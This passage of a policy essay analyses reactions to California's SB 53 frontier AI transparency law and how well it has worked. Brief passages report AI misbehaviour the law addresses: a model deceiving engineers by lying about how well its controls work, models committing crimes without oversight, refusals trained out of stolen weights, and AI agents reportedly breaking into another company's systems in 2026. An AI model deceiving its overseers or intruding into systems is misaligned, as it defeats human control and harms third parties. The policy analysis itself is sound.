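That gives the groups most of what they could reasonably want. Companies also have some flexibility because the 15-day reporting period begins when they discover the critical safety incident, and the Act doesn't define discovery. If engineers notice on 1 June that a model has deceived them, but conclude only on 20 June that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, the company could argue that its deadline is 5 July. The Attorney General might say it was 16 June.

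SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and security information from the documents they publish, but they must describe and justify what they remove. The business groups wanted the law to exempt this information from disclosure altogether, along with anything else "confidential or proprietary." A company can call almost any unpublished test proprietary, so this exemption could have left little of substance in the documents. It would also have let companies omit material without telling readers.

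The groups also worried that criminals or foreign governments might try to steal the summaries that large developers must send to Cal OES about the risks of using their models internally. This concern was legitimate. Cal OES must restrict the summaries to staff who need to see them, but the Act sets no technical security standards, so their safety depends on how well the agency protects them.

Their other complaints about the summaries were weaker. They called quarterly reports unnecessary, although the Act lets a company choose another reasonable schedule. They also claimed the Working Group had warned against this level of disclosure. The passage they quoted advises care in disclosing specific details of concrete vulnerabilities and says companies that can fix them should be told first, but it doesn't argue against sending confidential summaries to a state agency.

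The groups were also disappointed that the Act does not say that a developer is not responsible for a model that an unaffiliated company has substantially modified. The Act's whistleblower provisions disappointed them too, because they thought California's existing laws were enough. Those laws protect reports of illegal conduct, which the groups considered a clear line, but the Working Group had identified the limit to illegal conduct as a gap.

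### The groups that wanted a veto

CCIA had left room for amendments in the joint letter, but Lima-Strong reported that it later joined the Chamber of Progress in calling for a veto. On 13 October, two weeks after the signing, CCIA (2025) was still worried about the cumulative effect on innovation of SB 53 and AB 853, the law on disclosing AI-generated content. Laws that are tolerable individually can be expensive together, but these two deal with different subjects, so their total cost depends on how many companies they both cover and how much of the compliance work overlaps.

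In a letter on 12 August, the Consumer Technology Association (2025) asked for a veto if SB 53 reached Newsom unchanged. It called SB 53 and four other bills broad and heavy-handed. Lawmakers narrowed SB 53 considerably three weeks later, so the letter is poor evidence of what the association thought of the Act Newsom signed.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group had opposed the bill but did not attack the signing. Its chief executive, Ahmad Thomas, promised to keep working with the governor and legislative leaders so that new laws don't impose "undue burdens" on innovative companies. The Act gives the group a formal opportunity to do this, because the Department of Technology must consider the views of industry, academics, open-source developers and government bodies when it reviews the Act's definitions each year.

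### Why was the reaction milder?

Timing explains part of the difference. A company that opposes a bill has much more reason to attack it before the governor decides than after. Meta welcomed both the veto in 2024 and the signing in 2025, which suggests that companies tend to respond politely to the governor's decision either way. When Newsom signed SB 53, he also had two weeks left to decide on bills about companion chatbots and automated decisions at work, which gave technology companies another reason not to criticize him.

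Comparing what organisations wrote before the decisions on SB 1047 and SB 53 avoids this problem and still shows a real change. OpenAI moved from formal opposition to a request for alternative ways to comply. The California Chamber of Commerce moved from demanding a veto to asking for amendments. These shifts are good evidence that both found SB 53 easier to accept than SB 1047, but they don't show why.

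SB 53 may be better designed than SB 1047. Anthropic's endorsement supports this, because the company explained why disclosure should be compulsory and where the bill fell short. But Anthropic had also given SB 1047 cautious support, so it was never typical of the industry.

Another reading is that the Act requires few changes from the companies it covers. Anthropic named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as competitors that had already adopted practices similar to its own. For those companies, the main new burdens are the legal risk of breaking their own promises and the duty to report to the state. Critics took this as a sign that the industry had got what it wanted. But a law that requires few changes from good companies can be useful if it stops them from becoming less open later.

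Companies may also have expected a federal law to replace the Act before it affected them much. McCune said recent talks with the House and Senate about a federal standard were encouraging. OpenAI praised harmonisation, and even Clark called federal standards essential. The Hill reported that Republican lawmakers were increasingly pushing to override state AI laws. A company that expects Congress to act soon has little reason to spend money and goodwill fighting a state law.

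The low burden is the best-supported explanation, because it appears in the Act's text and in Anthropic's account of what companies were already doing. Hopes for federal preemption probably mattered more to Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI than to Anthropic, which had argued that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington."

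## How did AI safety advocates and critics of the industry read it?

The groups that sponsored SB 53 celebrated when Newsom signed it. Researchers and advocates who wanted stricter rules were less enthusiastic, though even they tended to call it a first step. They differed from the sponsors mainly over how the Act lets each company choose the safety promises that the state can enforce against it.

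### From a "setback" to a win

Senator Scott Wiener called the 2024 veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in a statement from his office. A year later, he thanked Newsom for convening the Working Group, helping to refine the new bill and signing it, KQED reported.

The sponsors' tone changed just as much. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, who had called the veto disappointing, now described SB 53 as a win for California "and the AI industry as a whole," according to Lima-Strong. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said California had shown it could lead on AI safety "without stifling progress," which was almost exactly Newsom's argument. Campaigners had good reason to praise the signing, because they would need Newsom's signature on later bills.

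Teri Olle directs Economic Security California Action, which sponsored the bill with Encode and the Secure AI Project. In 2024 she had blamed the veto on the power of a "deep pocketed tech industry." In Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025), she said technology executives had until then faced "no guardrails to prevent widespread harm," and that the state could now hold developers accountable to the public. Her group cared at least as much about CalCompute. Its statement *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) presents the computing cluster as a "public option" that would let Californians build AI tools without depending on a few corporations. Olle overstated the Act's support for the cluster when she spoke of "an investment in the computing power," since the Act provided no money for it.

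Sacha Haworth of Tech Oversight California, an advocacy group, called the law a key victory for the movement to hold "Big Tech CEOs accountable for their products." That also overstates the law, which creates no new liability for harm caused by products and no personal penalties for chief executives.

Support went well beyond groups that specialise in AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed more than 50 supporters, including labor unions, children's charities and the University of California, though it warned that some groups might not have updated their positions after the late amendments. More than 20 technology and youth safety groups also wrote to Newsom that children could be living in a safer world if "basic guardrails like this" had existed when social media began. The comparison doesn't work very well, because a version of SB 53 for early social media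 would have dealt with mass casualties and billion-dollar losses and done little about bullying or addictive feeds.

### Turning promises into duties

The main argument for the Act goes back to Wiener's complaint about the veto. He said in 2024 that AI companies had made admirable commitments to reduce risks, but that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public." In July 2025, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI praised SB 53 because it "codifies the voluntary commitments" of major technology companies. Calvin, a lawyer, had called the veto a dangerous gamble when he worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

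Before SB 53, no AI safety law required a company to follow its own published safety policy, though ignoring it might have been embarrassing. Under the Act, the Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer that violates its own framework. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought the law had required absurdly little of AI companies before SB 53. He said in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, that they faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops.

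Enforcement depends on somebody finding out that a company has broken its promise, which is why the sponsors strongly emphasized protections for whistleblowers. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Tech Brew's *What California's landmark AI law means for US tech regulation* (2025) that these protections were narrow because they are tied to the Act's definition of catastrophic risk. She is right about reports of danger, but a covered employee can also report a violation of the Act without showing that it puts lives at risk.

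The Act may also protect more people than its whistleblower section covers. As the Assembly committee notes, California's general whistleblower law already forbids employers from retaliating against employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of a law. Breaking a published framework now violates the law. A marketing manager who learns that her company skipped a promised safety test isn't a covered employee under SB 53, but the older law would probably protect her if she told the authorities.

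Wiener's office pointed to another benefit that voluntary policies had not provided, a duty to report dangerous deception by a model, which it called a "world-first requirement." It gave the example of a model that lies during routine testing about how well the controls on it are working. The public may never see the developer's report, but the state would learn about a problem that a company might prefer to keep to itself.

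### What critics found missing

Several critics wanted outside checks on AI companies. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, called the Act "a step forward" but said it needed "actual transparency," stronger minimum risk thresholds and technically robust third-party evaluations, according to Nolan (2025), in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*. He also thought the penalties were weak, even compared with those in the European Union's AI Act. Futerman, speaking for the Center for AI Safety, told Tech Brew that his organisation wanted external audits and a ban on some risky deployments, both of which SB 1047 had contained.

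In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation accepted SB 53 as a good first step for a state but opposed copying it into federal law. It argued that the Act has no systematic way to verify that companies keep their commitments. It also objected that SB 53 doesn't require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already on the market.

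That last objection is correct unless the company's framework promises to act on such a discovery, in which case the company must do so. Without that promise, the objection is a serious one for a law about catastrophes.

The group also quoted Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough," and that he was "just being candid." This is a much more modest claim than the one in his press release, where he said the law struck the right balance.

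Other critics objected to what the late amendments had removed. In San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which studies threats to humanity's survival, criticized the law for not requiring companies to report stolen model weights unless someone is hurt. She said such a theft should be "a huge, huge red flag." Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project and one of the bill's main backers, explained in the same article why a theft might be worrying. A developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief with full control of the weights can train those refusals away. If the company reports the theft only after it has led to an injury, the state can no longer prevent that injury.

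The San Francisco Public Press also noted that SB 53 gives the state no authority to review what companies redact from their published documents, whereas SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General access to the full versions. Companies must keep the unredacted text for five years, and the Attorney General could presumably demand it in a lawsuit, but officials would first need grounds to sue, and the redactions might hide those grounds.

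The article's most striking figure, $20,000 per life, is wrong. It comes from dividing the maximum penalty of $1 million by 50 victims, but the penalty is for breaching the Act's duties. A company that had met all of those duties would owe nothing under the Act, even after a disaster.

*California's Disclosure Gambit*, a post on Stanford Law School's website, gives the Act an average score of 1.75 out of 5 on four principles for responsible AI, though the score reflects one writer's choice of principles. Its stronger point is that enforcement depends entirely on an Attorney General who also has to deal with consumer fraud, antitrust, pollution and civil rights.

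### Vague, broken and weakened frameworks

Three hypothetical companies show how much the state could do about a bad framework. Each is a large frontier developer about to release a powerful model.

Company A publishes a framework that covers all ten required subjects in general terms. The company says it will test models as its experts see fit, apply proportionate safeguards and consult outsiders where useful. Its staff then spend one afternoon testing the new model, find nothing alarming and release it.

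The state could probably do nothing, because the company has kept its word. The Attorney General's best argument would be that the framework is not detailed enough to comply. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025), a developer can face a penalty if it fails to publish a "compliant document." But the Act sets no standard for how much detail is enough, so a judge would have to decide.

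Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks a company could go further and in effect announce that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. The Assembly committee's analysis gives this some support, since it says companies must explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risk. However, the Act defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating that risk, and a statement that the company has no protocols hardly fits that definition. The group's example is therefore doubtful, but Company A gets nearly the same freedom by being vague.

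Company B promises in its framework that two outside laboratories will test every new model for its ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. With a launch date approaching, it uses only one. It has broken its framework and faces a penalty of up to $1 million. If it claims in its transparency report that it followed the framework, it could owe up to another $1 million for the false statement.

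Someone might well notice that a laboratory is missing, because the transparency report must say how far outside evaluators took part, and a careful reader could compare it with the framework. An employee could also tell the Attorney General. But the Act gives the Attorney General no power to order the second test or halt the release. If waiting for the second laboratory would cost the company $20 million in sales, and the company cares only about money, it does better to skip the test and risk a $2 million penalty.

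Tsalidis described technology companies as "very transactional" and argued that they would have no reason to comply without a financial penalty. This is a fair reason to prefer a small fine to none, but an equally good reason to think a small fine will fail whenever a company stands to gain more than $1 million by breaking its promise.

Company C makes the same promise as Company B but decides on 1 May to drop the second laboratory. It must publish the new framework and a justification by 31 May. The truthful explanation that the laboratory was slow and expensive is enough, because the Act does not define a good justification and no official has to approve one. Company C then releases its model on 20 June after a single outside test and has complied with the law.

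Company C could be penalized only if it lied. For example, if it wrote that the second laboratory had never found anything useful, when its own records showed that the laboratory had once discovered a dangerous flaw, the Attorney General could seek a penalty for a false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

Company B tested its model more thoroughly than Company A and as thoroughly as Company C, but it is the only one of the three that clearly broke the law. A legal adviser who looked only at the penalties would tell every client to copy Company A. The case for relying on whistleblowers is also weaker, because an employee of Company A has no broken promise to report.

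### Would disclosure embarrass a careless company?

Supporters can reply that Company A faces pressure beyond legal penalties. Whatever its framework says, it must publish a transparency report, and if it did one afternoon of testing with no outsiders, an honest report would look weak beside a competitor's. Journalists, business customers and the company's own engineers could compare the two, and the engineers might prefer to work somewhere more careful.

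The ban on false statements makes that comparison harder to escape. It applies to statements about catastrophic risk generally, so it could apply to interviews and advertisements as well as the required documents. Company A can be careless or boast about rigorous testing, but it takes a legal risk if it does both. The ban is weaker against vague words such as "rigorous," which a company can defend as a reasonable opinion given in good faith.

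Competition could lead companies to do more or less on safety, depending on what their customers want. If large customers want evidence of safety, companies will try to publish more convincing reports than their rivals. But each company has a reason to test quickly and promise little if customers mostly want the most capable model first.

*California's Disclosure Gambit* expresses doubt that reputational pressure is enough. It describes the theory that disclosure laws work because investors, customers and the public punish bad conduct once they can see it, then lists cases where disclosure disappointed: financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash, environmental impact statements have not stopped ecological decline, and nutrition labels have not ended obesity.

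Disclosure did not solve the problems in these examples, but it may still have had some effect. We can't infer from obesity rates alone how people would have eaten without labels. Supporters used an equally loose example. Darius Emrani, a former autonomous vehicle engineer who runs an AI company, said in Wiener's release that transparency had made self-driving cars safer, but he gave no evidence there.

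A better reason to doubt that the market will discipline AI developers is that the victims of an AI-assisted epidemic may never have used the model. A restaurant with a bad hygiene rating loses customers because they are the people who might get sick. But a company that buys an AI model to write software has little selfish reason to care how well the developer tested it for biological risks, so its choice of supplier puts little pressure on the developer.

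Ji did not expect the transparency requirements to change much, because many of the largest developers already published the required information. "I don't see it as a huge sea change," she told Tech Brew, though she thought a requirement was better than nothing. Futerman observed that companies' voluntary disclosures were inconsistent and might stop without a law. That concern about the future is compatible with Ji's description of current practice.

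Requiring disclosure without setting standards can therefore change how companies behave, but mainly by discouraging silence, lies and broken promises. It gives a company much less reason to adopt a strict policy, and the penalty for breaking such a policy gives it some reason not to adopt one.

### A first law that others could strengthen

Woodside called SB 53 "really a first step" and described transparency requirements as "evidence-generating policy." On this view, lawmakers are an important audience for the disclosures. If the reports show that several companies have stopped using outside testers, the Legislature will know what to require next and find it harder to say there is no problem.

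This answers some of the criticism, since a weak framework can be useful evidence for a stronger law even if no customer reads it. But it also makes the Act's value depend on future politicians. A company can publish poor results for years if the Legislature doesn't act, and Cal OES cannot tighten the rules itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation was less worried about legislative inaction in California, where lawmakers pass hundreds of bills a year, than in Congress.

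There is some evidence that the first-step argument was realistic. Newsom later signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. This at least shows that he was still willing to regulate AI after SB 53. Disclosures under SB 53 may not have led to the new law, though, because the Working Group had recommended independent checking before SB 53 passed.

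### Harms that already happen

Another complaint is that SB 53 deals with the wrong dangers. The basis for it is in the Assembly committee's analysis, where the committee wrote that deepfakes, bias, privacy violations and lost jobs had already affected people, whereas SB 53 is about less established risks such as loss of control.

The committee described a secret experiment on Reddit in which chatbots posed as real people and tried to change users' minds. One claimed to be a Black man and criticised the Black Lives Matter movement. Even if a frontier model had written every message, SB 53 would not treat the experiment as a catastrophic risk, because it threatened neither mass casualties nor a billion dollars in damage. Stanford Law School's post similarly argues that a model trained on biased data will discriminate whatever its developer publishes about catastrophic risks.

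This is a fair description of the Act's limits but a weaker argument against signing it, because California was filling a gap other states had left. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that 38 states had passed more than 100 AI laws in the previous 12 months, most of them about consumer protection and bias, and that none shared SB 53's focus on catastrophic risk.

Newsom's vetoes of other bills strengthen the complaint. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), in *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, a review for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, counted six major technology bills that would have given Californians more protection but that he vetoed that autumn. Someone who worries more about unfair dismissal than engineered epidemics has a better case against his veto of SB 7, the bill on automated workplace decisions, than against SB 53.

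## How did observers in Washington and beyond read it?

Most outside commentators expected SB 53 to matter well beyond California, but they disagreed about whether that was good. Think-tank researchers and several Democrats in Congress thought others might copy its rules. The Trump administration and its allies objected to one state setting policy for the whole country. Journalists also asked how the law might affect Newsom's chances of becoming president.

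### A model for Congress and other states

Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, made the most detailed case for copying the Act. They argued that California and the federal government are best able to bind frontier developers, but that Washington had so far largely declined to do so. They thought the Act's disclosure rules would be useful elsewhere because they produce evidence for later lawmaking, and its federal route for incident reports because it shows how a state can regulate now and still make room for national rules.

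Observers expected other states to act before Congress did, because many legislatures wait for someone else to set a precedent. In New York, supporters of the RAISE Act could now argue that their state should at least match California's standard. A Republican in Michigan had introduced a similar bill that added outside audits.

Both authors work at the Carnegie Endowment, whose president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the Working Group. Singer was a lead writer of the group's report. They disclose Singer's role in a note but don't mention Cuéllar's. They describe the Act's gaps fairly, including the lack of audits and the high threshold for reporting an incident, but they are not independent judges of whether the group's approach should be copied.

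Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, led a bipartisan effort in 2024 to draft recommendations for federal AI legislation. He told the news outlet NOTUS that SB 53 was a step towards more transparency, "and that's a good thing," and credited Newsom with "fantastic leadership." The Times of San Diego (2025) ran the story a week after the signing, and Stocktonia also carried it. In the quoted remarks, Lieu supports transparency but doesn't propose that Congress adopt California's text. The reporter, not Lieu, suggested that the law could set a precedent for Democrats nationwide.

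In *Governing Frontier AI*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Tran (2025) admired the compromise behind the Act as much as its rules. Tran, a graduate student at Georgetown University, divided the AI debate into people who want to speed up development, people who fear catastrophe, and people who think talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. Tran saw SB 53 as an attempt to reconcile these groups by taking catastrophic risk seriously without halting innovation. As evidence, Tran cited opponents of SB 1047 who had praised the new law, including Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, and Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

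Their praise shows that support had grown among people who disliked the earlier bill, but it is weak evidence of whether people who worried about bias or fraud were satisfied.

Tran also called the federal route a new form of "cooperative AI federalism," in which a state accepts federal rules in place of its own even when Congress has not overridden state law. Tran applied the phrase to the state's requirements in general, but the clause as written covers only incident reports, so other states that copied it would spare companies only from filing those reports twice.

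Admirers of the Act also differed over whether it should be a minimum or a maximum for other AI laws. Singer and Phillips-Robins saw it as a standard for New York to match or exceed. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who had opposed SB 1047, called SB 53 "less than perfect" but said many people in the industry thought it much better than New York's bill, which she described as "over the top." Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, told NOTUS that it might be the "maximum piece of legislation" the two wings of the Democratic Party could agree on at the time.

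Nancy Pelosi, another critic of the 2024 bill, said the law had moved much closer to what she and others wanted. Days before the signing, Representative Ro Khanna called the bill a "strong start" and noted that the revisions avoided excessive liability, according to The Hill's *‘We have no peers’*. These comments help explain why SB 53 caused Newsom less trouble within his own party. They are weaker evidence that Democrats would later support a stricter law, since Khanna, Lofgren and Pelosi liked the bill partly because it demanded less.

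Americans for Responsible Innovation worried about using the Act as a national maximum. California's lawmakers can amend an outdated threshold, but Congress may take years to make the same change even when most people agree on it. The group therefore wanted any federal law to let an agency adjust which companies and incidents the law covers. It also wanted federal experts to have legal powers to respond if they learned of an imminent catastrophe. SB 53 gives no official such powers, and if Congress copied it while preempting state law, states could not add them.

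### Approval for a narrow law

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank that would normally be suspicious of a new technology regulation, praised SB 53 in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. It liked that the law requires disclosure rather than imposing technical requirements or official approval before release. Experts don't yet agree on how to measure dangerous behaviour in a model, so the foundation preferred rules that gather information to rules that set a standard too early.

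The foundation's main reservation was about the definition of a frontier model. It wrote that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, developers would need only an eighth as much computing to get the same result after four years. A model that took 1.6×10^26 operations to train in 2025, above the Act's threshold of 10^26, would take only 2×10^25 in 2029. The Act would then no longer cover new models as capable as those it used to cover, but would still cover older, less efficient ones.

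This is a stronger objection than the complaint that 10^26 is the wrong number, because any fixed number would have the same problem. The annual review could lead to a better definition, but the foundation doubted whether the Department of Technology could persuade lawmakers to adopt one each time.

The foundation also feared that the summaries of risk from internal use would become "bureaucratic sludge," since large developers must file them every quarter even if nothing has changed. It overlooked that a company can propose another reasonable schedule, but its broader point still holds, because routine filings are useful only if Cal OES has people who can recognise the one that matters.

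Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a right-leaning think tank, did not expect the Act to hold back innovation in the short term. He told NOTUS that the biggest developers believed their existing documents were largely what the law required. He was less sure about the longer term, and said people would judge California by its business climate in 2028 and by whether its residents got the same benefits from AI as people in Texas or Florida.

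### The fear of a patchwork

Companies usually release the same AI model nationwide. If every state writes its own rules, a developer has to learn and obey all of them, which costs money and may delay releases. Trump's adviser David Sacks described the result as "50 different states running in 50 different directions," in an interview covered by Bloomberg's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025). He said this would be hardest on small companies and start-ups.

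Critics also complained that one large state would end up governing everyone. R Street Institute's *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy*, written before the Legislature passed SB 53, called this the "California effect." Andrew Lokay, an analyst at Beacon Policy Advisors, told The Hill that a company may find it simpler to apply California's rules everywhere than to run a separate system for each state.

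The complaint that California is dictating rules to other states is in tension with the complaint that companies face a patchwork of state laws. Companies that follow California's rules nationwide have one standard to meet, even if they dislike it, and California isn't dictating to other states if each state's rules stay separate. The complaints can both be true only if different states are strictest on different subjects, so that a national company has to combine the strictest parts of each law. In autumn 2025 that was a prediction about 2026 and later, because SB 53 was the only frontier AI law any state had enacted and it had not yet taken effect.

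Federal officials were objecting to California's regulation of AI before Newsom signed the bill. At a Politico conference on 16 September, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said the government did not want California setting AI rules for the nation, and Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, also criticised the state's regulations, according to Akin's *Politico AI/Tech Summit* (2025). At a House hearing that month, Representative Kevin Kiley, a California Republican, called it "a fairly fantastical notion" that the state was the right body to regulate such a powerful technology. He wanted a national framework to stop California from driving policy for the country.

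After the signing, most of the criticism targeted state laws as a group. Punchbowl News' *Cruz says California AI laws should spur preemption* reported that Senator Ted Cruz said California's new technology laws were motivating him to try again to override state AI regulation. In *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025), Sacks accused Anthropic, one of the bill's supporters, of "regulatory capture," or bending regulation to serve its own business, and held it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy." Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) linked this dispute to Anthropic's endorsement of the California bill, though Sacks's quoted words don't name the bill.

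Politico's report of the signing, *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law*, quoted no one from the White House. The closest the administration came to an official verdict was a draft executive order it circulated on 19 November, seven weeks after the signing. The draft called SB 53 a "burdensome disclosure and reporting law," according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*. A passage quoted in *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025) attributes such laws to a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy" and says they create a patchwork in which the most restrictive states dictate national policy. The New Republic guessed that Sacks had written the draft, and the phrase about regulatory capture closely matches his October post about Anthropic.

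The final order, which Trump signed on 11 December, was milder. Ghavi, Glucksman and Katsuki (2025) note in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Challenging State AI Laws* that it dropped the explicit reference to SB 53 and used softer language about the inefficiency of differing state rules. Sacks said the next day that he was unsure whether the Justice Department would challenge California's laws, and called Colorado's AI Act "probably the most excessive." The administration still disliked state regulation, but by December SB 53 no longer seemed to be its main example of the problem.

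### Would the Act conflict with other states' laws?

Two laws conflict if a company cannot obey both, and only overlap if it can obey both by doing extra work. The table uses this test to compare SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act as its legislature passed it, the Michigan bill, and some rules that another state might adopt.

| Subject | SB 53 | Possible rule elsewhere | Can a company obey both? |
|---|---|---|---|
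| Safety plan | Publish one and follow it | The plan must be reasonable (New York) | Yes, with one plan that meets the stricter test |
| Audits | None required | Outside audits (Michigan) | Yes, by paying for the audit |
| Release of a dangerous model | Not banned | Banned if the risk is unreasonable (New York) | Yes, by withholding the model |
| Incident reports | To Cal OES within 15 days | More kinds of incident, or a shorter deadline | Yes, with two reports |
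| Redactions | Allowed for listed reasons | Fewer redactions allowed | Yes, by publishing more |
| Whistleblowers | Certain employees protected | Contractors protected too | Yes, by protecting both |

None of these combinations forces a company to break one law to follow another. SB 53 mostly sets minimum duties, so a company that does more still complies. A true conflict would need something like a state law forbidding companies to publish their safety plans. A ban on publishing only security details might not create one, because SB 53 already lets companies redact them.

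State laws governing a model's answers or decisions could conflict much more easily than disclosure rules like California's. One state might require developers to correct a model's answers for bias, while another might forbid them to alter those answers. SB 53 regulates neither answers nor decisions, so the argument against a patchwork of state laws is much weaker against it than against laws that do.

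Overlapping state laws can still be expensive even when they don't contradict each other, starting with the cost of lawyers to work out which ones apply. According to the Reason Foundation, Michigan's bill would cover any developer that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, regardless of computing power. It would therefore cover a developer that spent $120 million last year and whose largest model took 5×10^25 operations, though California's law would not. A developer that spent only $80 million but trained a model with 1.2×10^26 operations would have duties in California but not in Michigan.

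Duplication could do the most harm in incident reporting. If ten states each required a separate form by a different deadline, a company would have to fill in ten forms just when its engineers most needed to deal with the incident. California's federal route would not help, because it does not extend to other states' rules. A shared form and matching definitions would remove most of the duplication without any action by Congress.

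MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, pointed out eight days after the signing that New York's governor can ask for amendments to a bill already on her desk. She could therefore bring the RAISE Act closer to SB 53, which would weaken the argument that states were creating a patchwork of laws.

Another problem is that a company's promises in one state can become enforceable in another. If a large developer wrote a yearly audit into its framework to satisfy Michigan and then skipped the audit, California could seek a penalty. A cautious company might therefore keep separate documents for each state, which would make its promises harder to compare.

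Sacks's concern for start-ups fits SB 53 poorly. The R Street Institute cited an estimate that even a slight change to a privacy policy can cost a start-up $6,000 in legal fees, about 11 per cent of the roughly $55,000 it has each month to run the business. Several laws requiring such changes could hurt, but a company with that budget cannot train a frontier model, so SB 53 would not cost it anything directly. The institute also complained that the bill let the Attorney General decide who counted as a large developer, but lawmakers removed that power before Newsom signed.

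High compliance costs alone would not make the Act unconstitutional either. Opponents of state AI laws argue that these laws burden trade between states, which the Constitution limits even where Congress has not acted. In 2023, however, the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork that affected farmers in other states. Ghavi and colleagues read that decision to mean that heavy compliance costs alone don't prove a substantial burden on interstate commerce, though they thought the outcome of a challenge to AI laws was hard to predict.

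### A law for a presidential candidate?

Political observers thought Newsom signed SB 53 partly with the 2028 presidential election in mind. NOTUS wrote that the law strengthened his credentials on AI policy as he considered running. Politico called him a likely contender and said that signing the bill could help distinguish him from Trump, whose administration wanted to speed up AI development to beat China.

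Rinehart came closest to describing a motive, saying Newsom wanted to show that he was a pro-growth reformer who also responded to his constituents' concerns. He thought a framework supported by companies like Anthropic could be an asset in a presidential campaign. Representative Mark DeSaulnier, a California Democrat, said Newsom was already one of the most prominent candidates and that voters wanted Democrats to fight. Asked how the law positioned Newsom for a campaign, Lofgren replied, "I wouldn't consider him an expert."

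These observers were inferring Newsom's motives, and none of them reported a conversation in which he connected the bill to an election. In public, he emphasised the contrast with Washington. He criticised Sacks's attitude to AI at the Clinton event, and six days earlier his office had mocked Cruz over AI policy. In December the governor's office answered Trump's order with *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025), which listed protection against "catastrophic harms" among the achievements of state law. Newsom could have used the Act against Trump in this way whatever his reasons for signing it.

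Newsom's signing message fits less well with the theory that he mainly wanted a fight with Trump. He could easily have started one there, but he wrote about joint work with the federal government and offered to align California's rules with strong national ones.

Little evidence supports the claim, made in some versions of the political reading, that Newsom also wanted to stay on good terms with technology donors. NOTUS wrote that the leading AI labs had developed deep relationships with California politicians, but it named no donation connected to SB 53. The known gifts from technology executives to Newsom's campaign against a recall came before his 2024 veto, so they can't by themselves explain why he decided differently a year later.

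The theory is also hard to disprove. A veto would have pleased some of the industry, and a much stricter law would have sharpened the contrast with Trump. SB 53 did some of both, as an ambitious politician might want, but a governor who sincerely believed that California needed light rules on AI would have signed the same bill.

### Readings from abroad

The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, predicted in *Landmark laws for AI transparency* that the Act would have global repercussions because so many AI companies are in California. It said developers, regulators and users overseas would benefit from more public information about what frontier models can do and the risks they pose. The centre also thought the Act might be "the first of many dominoes," with pressure on Congress growing as more states passed laws.

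For a foreign government, the publication requirement is the most useful part. Australian officials can read a company's framework on its website without passing a law of their own, though they cannot fine the company for breaking it. The incident reports will help them less. The centre wrote that serious incidents would be disclosed to the public, but the Act provides only for anonymised yearly summaries. The centre also gave the maximum fine as US$10 million and said the Attorney General could adjust the definition of a large developer, but both provisions come from earlier drafts.

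Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote that governments "from Brussels to Beijing" were watching California's experiment, but they named no foreign official who had said so.

The foreign law that commentators most often compared with SB 53 was the European Union's AI Act, which also regulates general-purpose models. Politico identified two ways in which California requires more. Companies must publish their safety plans, whereas in Europe they send such material privately to the authorities. California also requires reports of some incidents that, according to Politico, the European rules don't cover, including dangerous deception by a model and crimes that a model commits without human oversight.

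The European law goes further in other respects. Brookings noted that it covers a broad range of high-risk uses as well as the most powerful models, and that its enforcement is tougher. The law's computing threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet falls between the two thresholds, by Epoch AI's estimate.

Brookings also suggested, incorrectly, that California would accept compliance with comparable federal standards, "like those in the EU AI Act." SB 53 allows this only for US federal rules.

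## Have Newsom's claims for the law held up?

Newsom made four claims for SB 53 that can be checked against later events. He said it could be a blueprint for other governments, that it would press Washington to act, that it would help the state monitor and respond to dangerous incidents, and that California's AI industry would keep thriving. By late November 2026, two other states had similar laws but the federal government did not. The industry was booming, though probably not because of the Act. The claim about monitoring had held up worst. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, it was unclear whether the Act required a report, and Newsom was soon seeking much stronger powers.

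### A blueprint for two states

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies three states that have enacted oversight of frontier AI: California, New York and Illinois. All three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that the California law inspired the other two.

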